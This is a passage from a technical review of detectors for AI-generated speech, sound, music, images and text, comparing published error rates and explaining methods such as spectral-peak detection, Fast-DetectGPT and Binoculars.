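Training on vocoder-made fakes gave better results in every comparison, but augmentation accounted for a large part of the overall improvement. The contrastive loss helped only with the vocoder-made fakes. The detector also had an equal error rate of 2.50% on WaveFake, which includes three vocoders absent from the detector's training data.

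On ASVspoof's own tests, ASVspoof fakes seemed to be better training data than vocoder-made fakes, at least partly because of the silence shortcut. With ordinary training, the detector trained on ASVspoof fakes had an EER of 2.98% on the 2019 evaluation set, and the one trained on vocoder-made fakes had 4.36%. When Wang and Yamagishi trimmed the silences, the EERs rose to 15.56% and 9.52% respectively.

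The method is easy to get wrong. An earlier batch of fakes came from vocoders that worked at a higher sampling rate, so the researchers had to convert the audio up and then back down. A detector trained on this batch had an EER of 41.06% on In-the-Wild, much worse than one trained on the ASVspoof fakes. The researchers suspect that the detector had partly learned the traces of the conversion, which fakes in the wild need not have. Tuning the vocoders on the genuine recordings first also helped. The method seems to need a pretrained front end, because two detectors without one gave unsatisfactory results.

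### What lies behind an error rate of 1%

*DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors of AI-generated content, reports that a detector using a version of XLS-R with about two billion parameters had an EER of 1.20% on a thousand-clip sample of In-the-Wild. Such a low figure could mean that the detector had found a cue common to all synthetic speech, or that its training had covered so many synthesisers that little in In-the-Wild was new.

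Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, built the detector and list its training data. It learned from 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of altered or synthetic speech, in more than 100 languages. The second group breaks down as follows:

| Kind of speech | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech and voice conversion | 6,164 | 34% |
| Genuine speech passed through vocoders | 8,826 | 48% |
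| Genuine speech cleaned up by a neural network | 1,822 | 10% |
| Genuine speech passed through neural codecs | 1,469 | 8% |

In-the-Wild was not part of this data, and Ge and colleagues report an EER of 1.23% on the full In-the-Wild set. One of their smaller detectors, with 317 million parameters, had an EER of 2.25% without augmentation. The detector that Wang and Yamagishi trained on ASVspoof 2019 fakes had an EER of 26.65%. These two detectors are about the same size, so model size does not explain the difference, most of which probably comes from the training data.

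The two-billion-parameter detector had an EER of 26% to 28% on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a harder test made up of genuine and fake audio that circulated online in 2024. The exact figure depended on whether the detector's training included augmentation. After further training on part of that collection, its EER on four-second segments fell to about 12%, so the fakes contained usable traces that it had missed.

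This favours broad exposure over a universal cue, but not conclusively, because Deepfake-Eval-2024 has much more background noise than the older datasets, and noise could hide a cue that is still there. A cleaner test would remove whole families of synthesisers from the 18,000 hours of training data, retrain the detector, and test it on those families.

Two other results in DetectZoo need care. The same detector had an EER of 8.80% on another dataset, Fake-or-Real, whereas Ge and colleagues measured 1.2% to 2.6% on two versions of that dataset. With a sample of a thousand clips, the gap is too large to be chance, but a different version of the dataset or different audio processing might explain it. ASVspoof 2019 is one of the detector's training sources, although DetectZoo presents the 0.60% EER there as success on data the detector had never trained on. Ge and colleagues held back only the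 validation files from each source, so the detector had probably trained on the test clips themselves.

### New generators in 2026

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about unseen generators. In the first, *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether cloned voices could get past a voice login. A speaker-verification system that wrongly accepted only 0.01% of ordinary impostors accepted 43% to 83% of cloned clips, depending on the cloning system. Voice logins therefore need a separate deepfake detector.

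A detector with an XLS-R front end, trained on fakes from three systems that clone Mandarin speakers, had an equal error rate of 0.83% on new speakers cloned by the same systems. The rate rose to 24.84% on eight other synthesisers, including some that use diffusion (generating sound by gradually removing noise) and some that take a written description of the desired voice.

Hong and colleagues conclude that detectors largely memorise the patterns of particular synthesisers. Yet the same detector had equal error rates of only 3.48% and 4.59% on two English datasets from ASVspoof 2021, whose synthesisers were also absent from its training data. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the failure, and the newer synthesisers may simply leave fainter traces. When the researchers inspected the results, they found that high-quality diffusion systems caused many of the errors. However, the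 test had only 169 fakes, about 20 per synthesiser, which is too few to support firm conclusions about any one of them.

*The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition to detect fake sounds such as alarms and gunshots. In its first track, the generators in the test were officially unseen, and the genuine clips also came from new collections. The best entry, which combined five models, had an EER of 0.30%, and the best single model had an EER of 1.20%.

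| | Voice-authentication study | Sound challenge, first track |
|---|---|---|
| Generators in training | 3 | 3 |
| Unseen generators in test | 8 | 3, including a new mode of a familiar one |
| Test clips | 326 | 4,000 |
| EER of an ordinary detector | 24.84% | 13.20% |
| EER of the best entry | not applicable | 0.30% |

Hong and colleagues tested one detector of a standard design, so it is fairer to compare the best entry's EER of 0.30% with the 13.20% of the challenge's own baseline, which also had a pretrained front end. The 0.30% was the best result from 1,748 valid submissions, and it will be somewhat optimistic if teams could see their scores between attempts. One of the three test generators, AudioLDM 2 working from audio, was also similar to one in the training data, AudioLDM 2 working from text, and it was the easiest for most entries to detect. But the best entry also had an EER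 of 0.30% on TangoFlux, which was new, compared with 19% and 20% for the baselines.

The second track used two generators that add sound to video, DiffFoley and FoleyCrafter. The training data included a small sample from DiffFoley but none from FoleyCrafter. The stronger baseline had an EER of 2.97% on DiffFoley and 17.01% on FoleyCrafter. One of the two best entries had EERs of 0.15% and 0.35%, which narrowed the gap between the two generators from 14 percentage points to 0.2.

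The baseline also used pretrained features, so they cannot fully explain the improvement. The AHU team, which had the best result in the first track, used a pretrained audio model called EAT with a classifier called AASIST. Another team's single model used the same pair and had an EER of 10.80%. AHU also matched the content of its genuine and fake training clips, compressed some of the audio, evened out the loudness and combined five models. Other successful teams added more genuine recordings or fakes made with vocoders. Yin and colleagues do not separate the effects of these steps, and the results may not carry over to every new generator. For example, EAT with AASIST did poorly on the unseen commercial generator in the *SynSFX* experiments.

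## Can a signature be predicted from how a generator is built?

A signature can be predicted for one common design. Many music generators end with layers that leave faint peaks in the sound's spectrum, and a short calculation gives the frequencies of those peaks before the generator has produced any songs. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) set out the calculation in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* and used it to build a detector. The detector is almost perfect on generators whose peaks it has learned, but it can miss nearly every song from a generator whose peaks lie elsewhere.

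### Why stretching a signal adds peaks

In a music generator, the decoder that produces the waveform usually upsamples with layers called transposed convolutions, or deconvolutions. A layer with stride k makes its input k times longer, as if it inserted k − 1 zeros after every value and then ran a short learned filter over the result to fill the gaps.

The zeros create the peaks. Suppose the input is 1, 1, 1, 1. A stride of 2 turns it into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. This equals a constant 0.5 plus an alternation between +0.5 and −0.5, which is a high-pitched tone that the input did not contain.

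Something similar happens to any signal. Let X(f) be the spectrum of a continuous signal. If a device samples the signal fₛ times per second, the spectrum of the samples is

fₛ × Σ X(f − n·fₛ), summed over all whole numbers n

so the original spectrum repeats at every multiple of the sampling rate. Normally these copies do not matter, because a sequence with fₛ values per second can only represent frequencies up to fₛ/2. Inserting zeros leaves the sum unchanged but raises the sampling rate to k·fₛ. The sequence can now represent frequencies up to k·fₛ/2, and that range includes some of the copies.

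The most conspicuous thing to be copied is the peak at zero frequency, which represents the signal's average value. Inside a network this average is rarely zero, because many layers add a constant to their output or replace negative values with zero. The peak therefore reappears at fₛ, 2fₛ and so on, up to the new limit. Counting the original, one layer produces

⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, a layer with a stride of 8 turns 1,000 values per second into 8,000. Its output can represent frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, and it has five peaks, at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz.

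The learned filter is unlikely to remove all the peaks. Filtering multiplies the spectrum by the filter's frequency response, and the response of a filter with only three, five or seven values changes slowly with frequency. Such a filter can make a broad region louder or quieter, but it cannot easily cut out many narrow peaks. An exception is a filter of k equal values, which cancels every peak except the one at zero frequency. This filter repeats each input value k times, which is the nearest-neighbour upsampling that Pons and colleagues proposed as a remedy.

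Afchar and colleagues argue that their result also covers linear interpolation, which amounts to inserting zeros and applying a triangular filter. Their claim seems doubtful for peaks that come from a constant, because interpolating between equal values gives the same value.

### The 161 peaks of Encodec

When a decoder has several of these layers, each layer copies the peaks that earlier layers made. If P is the product of all the strides, the finished audio has ⌊P/2⌋ + 1 peaks. Encodec, a neural codec that MusicGen and MAGNeT use, has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2. Their product is 320, so its output should have 161 peaks. The version of Encodec that produces 48,000 samples per second must start from 150 values per second (48,000 / 320).

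| Layer | Stride | Values per second after the layer | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,200 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6,000 | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 24,000 | 81 |
| 4 | 2 | 48,000 | 161 |

Every peak in the finished audio lies at a multiple of 150 Hz, from 0 to 24,000 Hz. The later layers also copy constants that enter partway through the decoder, and these copies appear at multiples of 1,200, 6,000 or 24,000 Hz. They add no new peak positions but should make some peaks taller, so the peaks' relative heights may reveal the individual strides as well as their product.

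The calculation does not use the training data or the learned weights, so the peaks' positions should depend only on the architecture. But the argument covers only simple chains of layers. It does not prove that the peaks remain when a network has non-linear functions between layers or connections that skip layers, so Afchar and colleagues also ran experiments.

### Testing the prediction

Afchar and colleagues measured the average spectrum after each layer of Encodec's decoder and found peaks at the predicted frequencies. They then trained another neural codec, DAC, four times without changing its design. Two of the runs used the same music collection, FMA, with different random starting points, and the other two used different collections. When they passed music through all four versions, the peaks appeared at the same frequencies and differed only slightly in height.

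This is strong evidence that training does not move the peaks, though it comes from a single design. The evidence that changing the design moves them is less direct. Afchar and colleagues trained a separate detector for each generator. The detectors for DAC, Encodec and Suno weighted clearly different frequencies, but the patterns for some other generators were harder to interpret.

*MUSEBENCH* reports a simple check in which a single click is passed through Encodec. A click has a flat spectrum, so the regular ripples in the output's spectrum must have come from the codec.

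### A detector with one weight per frequency

Afchar and colleagues' detector first averages a track's spectrum over time. Notes come and go over several minutes, so the melody mostly blurs into a smooth slope, while the peaks stay at fixed frequencies. The detector then estimates the slope from the lowest points in a sliding window and subtracts it. It usually keeps only frequencies from 5,000 to 16,000 Hz, which excludes most of the melody and the region that MP3 compression removes. Finally, a logistic regression multiplies the height at each frequency by a learned weight and adds up the results. Frequencies where the training fakes have peaks get positive weights.

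Afchar and colleagues first trained the detector without AI-composed songs. To make the fake examples, they passed genuine tracks from FMA through a codec's encoder and decoder. The main difference the detector can learn is therefore the trace of this processing, as with the speech fakes that Wang and Yamagishi made with vocoders.

The method is useful because many music generators, like some newer speech synthesisers, end with a codec's decoder. On test tracks, the detector correctly classified 99.87% of the genuine recordings, 99.68% of those passed through DAC and 99.81% of those passed through Encodec. A larger neural network from earlier work scored almost the same. The test fakes were also genuine music passed through codecs, so these figures do not show how well the detector would recognise songs composed by a generator. On that question, Afchar and colleagues cite the earlier work,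 in which a detector trained on a codec's output also recognised music from generators that use the codec.

### Suno and Udio

They next trained the detector on songs from two commercial generators, Suno and Udio, using the SONICS dataset. The table shows the share of tracks it classified correctly, alongside published results for SpecTTTra-α, a transformer with about 20 million parameters. The simpler detector has about 10,000.

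| Tracks | In training? | Peak detector | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | yes | 99.97% | 99% |
| Suno v3.5 | yes | 100.00% | 100% |
| Suno v3 | no | 100.00% | 96% |
| Suno v2 | no | 99.90% | 78% |
| Udio 130 | yes | 100.00% | 100% |
| Udio 32 | no | 39.83% | 96% |

For copyright reasons, SONICS does not distribute its genuine songs, so Afchar and colleagues used tracks from FMA instead. A detector could learn differences between the two collections that have nothing to do with AI. The failure on Udio 32 is some evidence that the detector did not rely only on such differences, because it would then probably have flagged those songs too.

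The peak detector did better than the transformer on the older versions of Suno and much worse on Udio 32. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio changed its architecture between the two versions, which would have moved the peaks. They could not check this because Udio's models are closed. The transformer presumably relied on another trace that the two versions share.

The transformer is still unreliable on new generators. Han, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Artifacts*, tested it on songs from eight newer systems, including Suno v5.5, and its F1 fell from 97.0% on SONICS to 64.6%. Their own detector, also trained on SONICS, scored 97.2% on the newer songs. They credit this result to the musical features it combines, which cover the voice, the audio effects and the overall musical structure. But two of its five components are RawNet2 and wav2vec 2.0, which researchers also use to find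 traces of synthesis in speech, so it may not rely on musical qualities alone. However, a version using only its component pretrained on music still scored 95.3%.

### What happens when a whole generator is new

MUSEBENCH tested the peak detector more broadly. It trained the detector on ten generators, then repeated the training with each generator left out in turn. The table gives the share of AI-generated tracks that the detector missed.

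| Generator | Missed when in training | Missed when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mustango | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| MAGNeT | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suno | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| MusicGen | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| JASCO | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| AudioLDM2 | 0.3% | 15.9% |
| Udio | 3.6% | 61.3% |
| Stable Audio Open | 1.8% | 92.7% |
| Riffusion | 3.6% | 96.6% |
| Lyria RealTime | 15.6% | 97.3% |

The detector misses only 3.6% of Riffusion's songs after training on others like them, so the songs must contain something it can use. Without that training, it misses almost all of them. The logistic regression learns where the peaks are, so it works only on architectures with peaks in much the same places. A detector based on a process-level signature can therefore still be source-specific.

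MusicGen and MAGNeT both use Encodec, which would explain why leaving out either one did little harm. MUSEBENCH suggests another explanation, that developers trained MusicGen, MAGNeT and JASCO on much of the same music. The shared codec is the more likely cause for this detector, because training data did not move the peaks in the DAC experiment. The Suno result is harder to interpret because the Suno and Udio tracks both came from SONICS, so the training data still contained fakes from the same collection when the researchers left out Suno.

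An advantage of the detector's narrow scope is that it flags few genuine tracks. MUSEBENCH also tested it on 8,672 tracks uploaded to FMA before 2010, and it wrongly flagged 5.6% of them. ResNet18, a convolutional network, looks far better at recognising new generators, missing fewer than 1% of songs from any left-out generator, but it flagged 71.6% of the same genuine tracks. Its apparent ability may be partly a tendency to flag unfamiliar music. MUSEBENCH points out that the peak detector may have the opposite bias, because a detector that rarely flags anything will also do well on genuine music.

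One possible way around the problem is to look for evenly spaced peaks, whatever the distance between them. MUSEBENCH treats the spectrum as a signal and computes the spectrum of that. Evenly spaced peaks then become a few sharp spikes, which appear in a clip from JASCO but not in a human performance. So far the method has been demonstrated on examples but not tested as a detector.

### Songs played at a different speed

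Because the peak detector looks for peaks at fixed frequencies, changing a song's speed can make it fail. Playing a song 10% faster raises the frequency of every peak by 10%, so a peak at 5,000 Hz moves to 5,500 Hz. People often speed songs up for TikTok videos, so a sped-up song isn't necessarily an attempt to avoid detection. In MUSEBENCH, changes to pitch and speed made the detector miss 93.6% of AI-generated tracks, while evening out their loudness made it miss only 5.2%.

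*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, a follow-up with two of the original authors, solves this by plotting the spectrum on a logarithmic frequency axis. If a speed change multiplies every frequency by a, then

log(a × f) = log a + log f

so every peak moves the same distance along the axis. The pattern shifts but keeps its shape. With 1,920 steps to the octave, as in the follow-up's detector, a 10% increase in speed moves the whole pattern by 264 steps.

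The detector learns a single template of the peaks, slides it along the axis and takes the best match as its score. The position of the best match also gives the speed change, with an average error of 0.0004 in the speed factor for songs from Suno v5. An extra term in the training loss rewards matches at the correct position.

The next table compares the two detectors on Suno v5 at speeds from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original. Each cell gives AUROC and then F1.

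| Training tracks | Test tracks | Original detector | Log-frequency detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | Normal speed | 1.000, 0.998 | 1.000, 0.998 |
| Normal speed | Changed speed | 0.745, 0.008 | 0.986, 0.732 |
| Changed speed | Changed speed | 0.817, 0.675 | 0.997, 0.986 |

Even without training on altered tracks, the new detector scores most fakes higher than genuine songs. Its F1 of 0.732 is low relative to its AUROC because many altered fakes score below its threshold. The improvement over the old detector was smaller for Udio. With training on altered tracks, the new detector had an F1 of 0.855 there, compared with 0.842 for the old one.

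Changing the pitch without changing the duration is harder to handle, because the software also stretches the audio in time, which alters the strength of the peaks. On pitch-shifted Suno v5 songs, the new detector had an F1 of only 0.279 but an AUROC of 0.963, so a new threshold might recover much of the loss.

The log-frequency axis does not solve the problem of new architectures, since the detector still needs retraining for other generators, according to the follow-up. The axis might help with differences in peak spacing, because a row of peaks 200 Hz apart is a stretched version of a row 150 Hz apart, but the pattern of strong and weak peaks presumably differs between generators too.

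### Image detectors and the final component

Many image generators end with a decoder that turns a small compressed version of the picture into pixels. Liu and colleagues, who group generators by their final component, passed real photographs through only that component and trained a detector to tell the results from the originals. The codec method for music makes its training fakes in much the same way.

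The training fakes came from three kinds of final component used in image generators: the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a decoder that rebuilds pictures from discrete codes, and a network that adds detail to a low-resolution picture. A large pretrained vision model, fine-tuned on 100 selected fakes from each kind and some genuine photographs, had an average accuracy of 98.83% on 22 test sets from unseen generators. It scored 98.0% on Adobe's Firefly and 99.1% on Midjourney, neither of which has a public design. It also scored at least 98.5% on satellite pictures from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2.

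The detector seems to apply much more widely than the peak detector for music. When Liu and colleagues trained it only on fakes from the Stable Diffusion decoder, it was still 99.7% accurate on DALL·E 3 and LlamaGen, which they place in the other two groups. It must have learned something that different final components share.

A study of inpainting, in which a generator replaces part of a genuine photograph, suggests what that might be. Many inpainting tools pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, which compresses it and then rebuilds it, even if the user wants to change only a small area. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested which part of the result detectors respond to. One detector, Corvi2023, flagged the following shares of pictures as fake:

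| Picture | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | 1% |
| Genuine photograph passed through the autoencoder | 91% |
| Ordinary inpainted picture | 89% |
| Inpainted picture with genuine content put back in the edited area | 88% |
| Picture from an inpainting tool that works directly on pixels | 10% |

Corvi2023 was detecting the trace that the decoder leaves across the whole image, and the generated content made almost no difference. The detector flagged photographs that contained no generated content, and it missed most of the pictures from the tool that does not use an autoencoder. When Nebioglu and colleagues showed it only the unedited background of ordinary inpainted pictures and matching photographs, its accuracy was 94.9%, compared with 94.2% for the whole picture.

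Nebioglu and colleagues attribute the trace to compression. An autoencoder's compressed version of a picture has limited room, so it keeps the visible content but loses much of the fine random noise that a camera sensor adds. The rebuilt picture therefore has less energy at high spatial frequencies. They found that passing a photograph through the autoencoder accounted for 97% of the change in the background's spectrum. Other decoders probably lose noise in a similar way, which might explain the wide scope of Liu and colleagues' detector.

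If so, the signature is process-level, but it comes from rebuilding a picture rather than inventing its content. Better autoencoders may weaken this signature. Nebioglu and colleagues found that detection across four inpainting systems closely followed how much each system had altered the background, but four systems are too few to establish a general rule.

Image detectors have done poorly on more recent generators. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors, without retraining them, on pictures from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. Most were close to 50% accurate, and the best reached 55.4%. One of them, NPR, looks for relationships between neighbouring pixels that upsampling creates, so it should in principle work on many generators, but it recognised only 5.4% of the generated pictures.

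Retraining on 12,660 pictures, half of them from the same 26 generators, raised NPR's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.5% and that of another detector, AIDE, from 49.7% to 87.1%. The new pictures therefore still contain usable traces that the original detectors did not recognise. Newer generators may not be the only cause of the low accuracy before retraining, because Ding and colleagues saved every picture again as a JPEG, which can remove fine detail that some detectors need. The detector by Liu and colleagues was not among the 15 detectors, so it is unclear how well training on final components works for these generators.

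## How do probability-based tests for machine text work?

Probability-based tests use a language model to measure how likely the words in a passage are. Machine text usually scores higher than human text. The tests don't require a watermark or, unlike trained text classifiers, machine-written examples to learn from. They can work much less well when the model used for scoring is a poor match for the one that wrote the passage.

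### Likelihood and perplexity

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model samples one at a time. Before each draw, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far. A test runs the finished passage through a language model, called the scoring model, and looks up the probability of each token that actually appears. If p(xᵢ) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it, the log-likelihood of a passage of L tokens is

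log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_L)

Dividing this by −L gives the log-perplexity, and the exponential of that is the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Human writers choose words for their own reasons, so their text tends to have higher perplexity. In *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), log-likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.868 on text from five open models when the model that wrote each passage also scored it. One weakness is that some subjects are more predictable than others, whoever is writing.

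### Fast-DetectGPT

Fast-DetectGPT corrects for this by comparing the passage with the other tokens that the model could have produced at the same positions. It keeps the preceding text fixed and works out the mean and variance of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's distribution. For position j, with the sums running over every token v in the vocabulary,

μⱼ = Σ p(v) log p(v)

σⱼ² = Σ p(v) (log p(v))² − μⱼ²

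Adding these up over all positions gives μ and σ² for the whole passage. The score is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

and the test flags the passage if d(x) is above a threshold. A second model can also supply the alternatives, in which case its probabilities replace p(v) as the weights. The calculation needs only one pass through each model. An older test, DetectGPT, rewrote the passage about a hundred times and scored every rewrite, which took 340 times as long.

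Suppose a passage begins with "She" and the scoring model gives the next three tokens the invented probabilities below. For simplicity, these probabilities don't depend on the previous word. The logarithms are natural.

| Position | Possible tokens | Mean log-probability | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smiled 0.5, waved 0.3, nodded 0.2 | −1.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | at 0.6, to 0.3, with 0.1 | −0.90 | 0.32 |
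| 3 | him 0.7, them 0.2, nobody 0.1 | −0.80 | 0.49 |
| Total | | −2.73 | 0.94 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.94, or 0.97. The passage "smiled at him" uses the most likely token at each step. Its log-likelihood is log 0.5 + log 0.6 + log 0.7 = −1.56, so its score is (−1.56 + 2.73) / 0.97, or about 1.2. The passage "waved to him" has a log-likelihood of −2.76 and a score of almost zero.

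Three tokens are far too few to classify a text reliably. If the first pattern continued for 12 tokens, the numerator would be four times as large but the standard deviation only twice as large, so the score would double to 2.4. Longer passages are therefore easier to classify.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues found that machine text usually scored around 3 and human text around 0 when the model that wrote the machine text also did the scoring, with an average AUROC of 0.989. Text sampled from the model's full distribution would score zero on average, because μ is the average log-likelihood of tokens drawn that way. The positive scores probably come from settings that make generators favour likely tokens even more, such as ignoring all but the top few candidates. A model that predicts human writing well should give human text a log-likelihood close to μ, so human text also scores near zero. The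 test therefore detects an excess of likely tokens, which is common among text generators but not an unavoidable result of sampling.

### Binoculars

A prompt can make a model likely to write text that would be improbable without that prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together, so the reply seems unlikely to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. Its perplexity was well above the averages for both human and machine text, so a test that used only perplexity would have attributed it to a person.

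Their test, Binoculars, divides the log-perplexity of the passage by a cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model finds the tokens that another model would choose at the same positions. The standard version uses Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model that its developers trained further to follow instructions. If q(v) is a token's probability under Falcon-7B and p(v) its probability under Falcon-7B-Instruct, then

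B(x) = log p(x) / Σ q(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all positions and all tokens. Both parts are negative, so the ratio is positive. A low score means that the passage is more predictable than its context would suggest, and Binoculars flags anything below about 0.9. After an odd phrase, both models are uncertain about what comes next, so both parts of the fraction grow and the ratio changes little. The capybara passage scored 0.73, and Binoculars correctly flagged it.

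The denominator in Binoculars is the same quantity as μ in Fast-DetectGPT when a second model supplies the alternatives, so Binoculars takes a ratio where Fast-DetectGPT takes a difference. If a single model fills both roles in the invented example, "smiled at him" has a Binoculars score of 1.56 / 2.73 = 0.57 and "waved to him" scores 1.01. Real human text also averages about 1.

Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.01%, but a rate that low is hard to measure. The news part of the test had 2,500 human texts, so an FPR of 0.01% there means no false alarms, which could also happen if the true rate were 0.1%. Binoculars also correctly classified 99.67% of essays in a set by non-native English writers, whom some commercial detectors often wrongly flag.

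The test flags some famous human writing as machine text. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of 11 well-known texts fell on the machine side of the threshold. These texts appear so often in training data that language models predict them almost word for word. At the other extreme, strings of random tokens scored about 1.35 and were classified as human.

### The scoring model as a stand-in

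The tests work best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the passage. Usually the tester does not know which model that was, or its owner does not publish the probabilities, so the tester has to use another model.

The loss of accuracy depends on how well the substitute models match the source model. When Bao, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-J to supply the alternatives and GPT-Neo to score the passages, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC for the five open models fell only from 0.989 to 0.968. But on news articles by Llama-13B, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.947 to 0.731. They suspect this is because GPT-Neo and Llama were trained on different text. Fast-DetectGPT therefore tests for a process-level signature, but the models it uses to measure that signature suit some sources better than others.

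In a small demonstration in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) asked five language models to polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, using four slightly different prompts. They ran Fast-DetectGPT on the results, once with GPT-Neo and once with Falcon-7B. One version by GPT-4o-mini received a 62% chance of being machine text with GPT-Neo and 47% with Falcon-7B, so a 50% cutoff would produce opposite verdicts. A version by DeepSeek-V3.2 received 50% with GPT-Neo and 79% with Falcon-7B.

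Most of the 20 versions stayed on the same side of 50%, though. The case study shows that the verdict can change, but not how often it would on ordinary text, because the passage is short, famous and largely Turing's own. Turing's original scored 33% with GPT-Neo, higher than half of the machine-edited versions.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared stand-ins on a larger scale in *Once a Response, Always a Response*. The table gives the AUROC of both tests on two collections, RealDet and the part of DetectRL that mixes several source models.

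| Scoring model family | Fast-DetectGPT, DetectRL | Binoculars, DetectRL | Fast-DetectGPT, RealDet | Binoculars, RealDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.894 | 0.907 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.823 | 0.833 | 0.908 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.675 | 0.660 | 0.747 | 0.730 |

The choice of scoring model made far more difference than the choice of test. Model size does not explain the difference, because the 1-billion-parameter Llama model did almost as well as the 8-billion-parameter one and much better than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. No scoring model was always best. Falcon-7B came first on RealDet but was well behind the Llama models on DetectRL.

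A good average can also hide poor results on a source that the stand-in fits badly. Geng and Poibeau cite an evaluation in which Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.55 on text from Claude, but at least 0.88 on text from several other models. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars often missed machine text in languages such as Urdu, probably because the Falcon models write those languages poorly. It also missed 58% of 129 replies they collected from GPT-4 in March 2024, compared with 3% of those from Gemini Pro. Yet it had missed only about 10% of the GPT-4 replies in an existing collection with similar prompts. A newer version of GPT-4 might explain the gap, but Hans and colleagues did not test this.

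### Looking for a better stand-in

One option is to score text with a stronger model. However, companies' interfaces may reveal the probabilities of only some tokens, and Fast-DetectGPT needs the whole distribution. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing probabilities. In its example, the tokens "Joe", "Biden" and "Donald" have probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11 after "President". If an interface listed only these three, the method would have to spread the remaining 0.28 over the rest of the vocabulary.

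Another approach is to adapt the stand-in to a suspected source. *kNNProxy* (2026) does this without retraining the scoring model, and raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.974 to 0.990 on the Mix8 benchmark. This method requires some knowledge of the source, so it is less suited to unidentified models.

Fu, Guo and Li (2025), in *DetectAnyLLM*, instead train the scoring model for detection. They start from the Fast-DetectGPT score and adjust the model so that human text scores close to zero and machine text close to a chosen positive number. Earlier methods trained the scoring model to imitate the generators in the training data, which Fu and colleagues blame for poor results on other generators. Their detector had an average AUROC of 0.935 on part of a benchmark with text from 17 language models, 13 of them proprietary. But it has to be trained on labelled machine text, and not needing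 such text is one of the main advantages of a probability-based test.

A simpler repair is to limit how much each token can count towards a human verdict. Because the tests add up logarithms, a few tokens that the scoring model finds extremely unlikely can otherwise outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) applies such a limit to Binoculars. When human passages replaced 20% of a machine text at random places, the limit raised the true positive rate by 27 percentage points at an FPR of 5%. The paper studies edited text, but it cites other work that used a similar limit to reduce errors from a mismatched stand-in. A limit also discards some real evidence of human authorship.

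### Instruction tuning and the prompt

Most chatbots have undergone instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of good replies and often on human ratings. This seems to make their text easier to detect. With the same stand-ins, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.870 on GPT-3, which had no such training, and 0.962 on ChatGPT. Bao, Zhao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning pushes a model towards high-probability tokens. However, the prompts also differed, since GPT-3 continued the opening of a human text while ChatGPT received instructions to write as, for example, a news writer. The AUROC for GPT-4 was 0.906, so instruction tuning does not guarantee easy detection.

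Instruction tuning also helps on the scoring side. Hans and colleagues gradually trained Falcon-7B to follow instructions and used it as the second model in Binoculars. Detection improved almost steadily with more training.

A prompt can affect the signal through its topic, as in the capybara example, or through the style it asks for. Asking Llama-2 to write like a pirate reduced Binoculars' detection rate by only about one percentage point. In the Turing case study, however, GPT-3.5's score with GPT-Neo was 27% when the prompt began "Polish" and 79% when it began "Please polish". Each prompt got only one reply, so much of that difference could be chance.

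### Latent prompt restoration

Two methods from 2026 look for a different trace of the process, the effect of the prompt. A chatbot's text is almost always a reply to a prompt that the reader does not see. The methods test whether supplying some kind of prompt changes the text's probabilities in a way characteristic of machine text.

Bao, Ren and colleagues call their version EchoPrompt. It works as follows:

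1. Put a fixed introduction in front of the passage. It tells the scoring model that it is a helpful AI assistant and that what follows is its own response to a user's request.
2. Compute the log-probability of each token with an instruction-tuned model that sees this introduction.
3. Compute the log-probability of each token with the base version of the same model, without the introduction.
4. Subtract the second from the first, average over the passage, and flag the passage if the result is above a threshold.

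The introduction is the same for every passage and contains nothing about the real prompt. Bao, Ren and colleagues chose it by comparing candidates on 500 human answers and 500 ChatGPT answers, then tested the idea on single models. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the introduction raised the average log-probability of machine text by 0.038 per token and lowered that of human text by 0.042.

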